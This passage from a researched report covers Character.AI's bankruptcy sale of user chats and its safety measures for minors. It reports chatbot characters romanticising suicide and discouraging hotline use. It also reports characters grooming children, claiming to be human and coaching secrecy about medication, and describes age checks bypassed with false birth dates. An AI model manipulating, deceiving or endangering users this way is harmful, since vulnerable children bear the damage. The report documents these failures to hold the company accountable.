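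The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, was also concerned. It called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" about whether the company could sell chats, Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. But when a user asked whether conversations were private, the chatbot replied that it would not share them "without your explicit permission" and called itself a "safe, confidential space". According to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), the court ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data and advise the judge.

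The bidder Smirks and Pangs made the dispute worse. Its backers registered it in Delaware on November 13, and Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder the next day, at $10 million in cash. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial sponsor secret, arguing that disclosure could expose the sponsor's investment strategy. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge approved the bidder only on condition that Character.AI name the sponsor. The sponsor was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

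By then 42 attorneys general had objected to the sale. It covered the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belonged to minors. It also covered IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. In some of the chats, users discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" and "physician" characters. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the line in the privacy policy that the states relied on: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Oregon's justice department added that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). The states objected separately to Disney's licence.

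Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.AI valued at more than $32 million, including the $24.7 million in cash. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that the new owner would keep running the app, and that chats would move with it so people could keep using their accounts. It also said that no under-18 accounts or their associated data would go to the buyer.

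That was a real concession to the states, but if the exclusion relies on registered ages, it will miss any child who entered a false one, as B.R. in the Texas suit presumably did. The states had also asked the court to protect chats that users wrote as minors. The exclusion wouldn't cover someone who confided in a character at 16 and is now 19, because that person no longer has an under-18 account. It also doesn't protect adults' chats, which can be just as private.

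It is also unclear what will happen to the excluded data. Deleting it would protect children's privacy but could destroy chat logs that families need as evidence.

As of December 6, 2026, the bankruptcy court had not ruled on either sale. It had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). Character.AI expects to complete both sales around December 31 if the judge approves them. A second bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the app if the sale to Smirks and Pangs is not completed.

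## From a teen model to the end of open-ended chat for minors

On October 23, 2024, the day after Megan Garcia filed the Florida suit, Character.AI published its condolences and a list of new safety features. Over the next 13 months it built a separate model for teenagers, offered reports to parents, and then closed open-ended chat to minors. The earlier measures were meant to make open-ended chat safer, and the strictest of them worked only if a child had registered under their real age.

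### Crisis pop-ups and disclaimers

The company began with a pop-up that directed users to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline when the system detected keywords related to suicide or self-harm, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. It also said it would get better at finding and removing inappropriate content, especially in minors' chats. Futurism reported that in a later post the company promised a revised disclaimer that chats are not real and a notification after an hour of use.

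The pop-up did not depend on age, so it could reach children who had registered as adults. But a keyword filter misses what a user says indirectly. In Sewell Setzer's last exchange, he and the character talked about him coming "home", a word that such a filter would be unlikely to flag. A pop-up also alerts only the user. Juliana Peralta mentioned 55 times that she intended to end her life, according to a *60 Minutes* report that Kentucky cites in its complaint.

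Shortly after the Florida suit, Futurism's reporters found many characters devoted to suicide. Their profiles advertised skill in suicide prevention, but in conversation they romanticised suicide, as Dupré recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026). When the reporters told one character that they wanted help from people, it responded as if offended and discouraged them from contacting a hotline, so a pop-up on the same screen could do little.

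### The teen model and the stated birth date

In December 2024 Character.AI announced a separate version of its language model for users registered as under 18. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports that the company said it had developed the model over the preceding month, so the work began before the Texas families sued on December 9.

The company designed the teen model to produce fewer sensitive or suggestive replies, particularly romantic ones. BOOM's *Character.AI Rolls Out Teen-Focused Safety Features Following Lawsuit Allegations* reports that the company also set out to block unsuitable replies more aggressively and to catch inappropriate messages from users. Minors lost the ability to edit a character's replies, which had let users steer the ones that followed.

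Character.AI also closed some characters to minors. Futurism tried several with accounts registered to users aged 14, 16 and 17, and could not open characters based on real people such as Jeff Bezos and Billie Eilish. The same characters all worked on an adult account.

The reporters needed only a different birth date to get past the block. According to the Commonwealth of Kentucky, Character.AI relied entirely on the date users typed in at sign-up and did not check it until late 2025. A child who entered an earlier year got the adult model and characters, and teenagers had more reason to do this as the company restricted the teen version.

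The company's records can't show how many did. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), summarising figures in the states' bankruptcy notice, reports that about one in ten US accounts had a stated age under 18 as of March 2025. But Futurism described the user base as largely minors. If Futurism was right, most of the children on the app were not using the teen model.

### What parents could see

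In March 2025, Character.AI launched Parental Insights, a weekly email to parents about their teenager's use of the app. The email listed the teenager's average daily time on the app, the characters they talked to most, and the time spent with each one, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). It did not include the chats themselves. This protected teenagers' privacy, but a parent could learn that a child spent two hours a day with a character without knowing that the chats were about self-harm.

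The teenager had to switch the feature on in the account preferences and enter a parent's email address. Futurism called it "absurdly easy for teens to bypass". Parents like A.F. and Cynthia Montoya, who did not know that their children used the app, would have received nothing unless the child chose to tell them.

### Tests with accounts registered to children

The child-safety campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative published the most detailed test of these safeguards, *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, in September 2025. Adult researchers posed as five fictional children aged 12 to 15. They registered each account under the child's age, except the 12-year-old's, which they registered as 13 because the app did not accept anyone younger.

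For each child, the researchers chose ten characters that had at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked with each one for 15 minutes and gave the child's age within the first five minutes. They then talked for 30 to 60 minutes with the 26 characters that had offered ideas and asked questions of their own. In about 50 hours, they counted 669 harmful replies, or roughly 13 an hour.

| Category | Harmful replies | Example |
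|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Adult characters told children to hide a romance from their parents |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Characters insisted that they were human |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | A character suggested robbery as a way to get money |
| Mental health risks | 58 | A character explained how to hide from parents that a child had stopped taking antidepressants |
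| Racism and hate speech | 44 | A character helped plan the humiliation of a transgender classmate |

The accounts were registered to minors, and the researchers repeated the child's age in the chat, so the teen safeguards should have applied and false birth dates cannot explain these results. Characters modelled on the athlete Patrick Mahomes and the singer Chappell Roan also talked to the child accounts, which suggests the company did not consistently block characters based on real people.

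The figure of 13 an hour is a less reliable guide to what an ordinary teenager would have encountered, because the researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves and spent the most time with the most responsive characters. They also didn't test adult accounts for comparison, so the study cannot show how much harmful content the teen model prevented. But they published the full transcripts, so readers can judge the replies themselves.

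In an earlier assessment, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, found some promise in the app, including as a comfort for lonely users, but warned of unhealthy attachments. It also found that teenagers could easily reach explicit role play in voice mode, according to a passage quoted in Kentucky's complaint.

### The decision of October 2025

On October 29, 2025, six weeks after A.F. testified in the Senate, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that until then, the company would limit these users to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit over the following weeks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the change would affect about 10% of the app's 20 million users.

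The company could no longer rely on a typed birth date, because any teenager who wanted to keep chatting now had a strong reason to enter a false one. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company built its own model to estimate users' ages and combined it with tools from Persona, an outside verification firm. The model uses signals such as login information and activity on the app, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* adds that these signals include the type of character a user chooses.

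If the model predicts that a user is under 18, the company immediately moves them to the restricted version. PiunikaWeb, citing a Character.AI employee's Reddit posts, reported that an adult misjudged as a minor can submit a selfie, and may have to show a government ID if the selfie does not settle the question. Most adults therefore never have to prove their age. But a new account has little activity to judge, so a child who gave a false birth date could probably chat for a while before the model flagged the account.

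Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with characters, generate images and read their old chats. The company wanted them to use characters for creative projects instead of companionship, according to Engadget's *Character.AI to ban teens from talking to its chatbots*. K-12 Dive reported that Character.AI also promised to launch and fund an AI Safety Lab, an independent nonprofit that would develop safety techniques for AI entertainment.

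### The company's reasons and the pressure on it

Character.AI said it was responding to news reports and to questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". By that reasoning, a better teen model would not have been enough, because the risk might lie in the long, unscripted relationship rather than in any single reply. The explanation was also convenient, because it let the company end open-ended chat for teenagers without conceding that its controls were far from perfect, as a ParentsTogether Action study had suggested a month earlier.

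Pressure on the company had grown for months. Besides the families' suits, it faced a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into how chatbots from seven companies affect children. Disney had demanded that it remove Disney characters, alleging that some of the company's chatbots were sexually exploitative. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots that October. The day before the announcement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal presented a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Hawley had chaired the hearing at which A.F. testified.

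The company later told the Kentucky public radio station WKMS (2026) that it had gone "much further than the law requires". That was a fair defence, since the Senate bill had not passed and the company was giving up a tenth of its users while losing money. But it had let teenagers keep using open-ended chat through a year of lawsuits, so it seems unlikely that it would have acted when it did without the threat of regulation.

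### Praise, doubts and the teenagers who lost their characters

Matthew Bergman, the families' lawyer, said he had not seen another company "take responsibility in this manner" in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, compared the decision to age ratings for films and video games, which those industries also adopted voluntarily.

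Garcia called the age checks "meaningless without transparency" about how they would work. Meetali Jain, who directs the Tech Justice Law Project and represents several of the families, also asked how the company would protect users' privacy. Age checks that ask for selfies and identity documents require users to trust the company that collects this data, or at least its contractor. Jain's question became more pressing a year later, when the bankrupt company put its users' data up for sale.

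Jain also warned against suddenly cutting off teenagers who had come to depend on the characters. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes one teenager who wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days," and describes another who used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist were not available. The case of Nina, the New York girl who attempted suicide after her mother blocked the app, shows why the concern was serious. The company did taper access, but over less than four weeks, and a daily time limit does not help a teenager find someone else to talk to. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that the company also provides a list of mental health supports and creative alternatives for young people.

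The ban also affected teenagers who had used the app without becoming dependent on it. Researchers who studied young people's creative uses of AI characters argue in The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) that the ban ended playful and expressive experiments along with the harmful chats. Stories and videos preserve some of this but do not let a teenager improvise with a character that responds.

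Others thought the ban too narrow. Jain said the features that make children dependent also work on adults, and predicted that the next lawsuits would focus on adults. The company's reasoning partly supports her, because if open-ended chat can do harm even with perfect content controls, turning 18 does not remove the risk. Society lets adults take risks that it denies to children, but that is a weaker reason to exempt them from the ban when a product encourages its users to mistake it for a person.

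### Whether the ban held

The ban took effect unevenly across countries. At first Character.AI checked ages only in the United States. Australia's eSafety regulator reported that, after it formally asked the company about its safety practices, Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia in early 2026 and removed the chat function from its under-18 version there.

In the United States, *60 Minutes* reported on December 7, 2025 that researchers had logged in with a fake age and clicked past a suicide-help message to keep chatting. They ran the test after the company announced its changes, but it is unclear from Kentucky's account of the broadcast whether they ran it after November 25. The test showed that a false birth date could get someone in, but not that a child could keep chatting for months while the age model gathered evidence. Kentucky's complaint, filed a month later, alleges that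 children could still easily reach open-ended chat with a fake birth date and other known workarounds.

Kentucky also objects to Stories, one of the features that replaced open-ended chat. Teenagers use it to set up scenarios between characters, and the state alleges that the results include explicit relationships and violence. If so, some of the content that the company's teen filters had failed to stop remained available after it removed long private conversations.

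In October 2026, the states that intervened in the bankruptcy made similar criticisms. According to Bot Mutiny, they said the ban applied only to users whom the company correctly identified as minors, that children could get around it, and that it did not cover Stories. These are allegations, and neither the states' notice nor Kentucky's complaint, as made public, includes an estimate of how many minors still use open-ended chat. The ban almost certainly reduced the number, because it removed the feature from every account with a stated age under 18, but it is unclear how many children remained on adult accounts.

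Character.AI kept adding safeguards for the users who could still chat. In 2026 it announced more help for people who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, closer monitoring of conversations, and a way to block other users, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. It is less clear what happened to the AI Safety Lab, which the company had promised to fund less than a year before it filed for bankruptcy.

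The states also pointed out that the ban was voluntary and a buyer could reverse it. They asked the bankruptcy court to require any new owner to restrict minors' open-ended chats and to check ages by more than a stated birth date. Excluding minors' accounts from the sale would not ensure these protections, because a new owner could let teenagers open new accounts.
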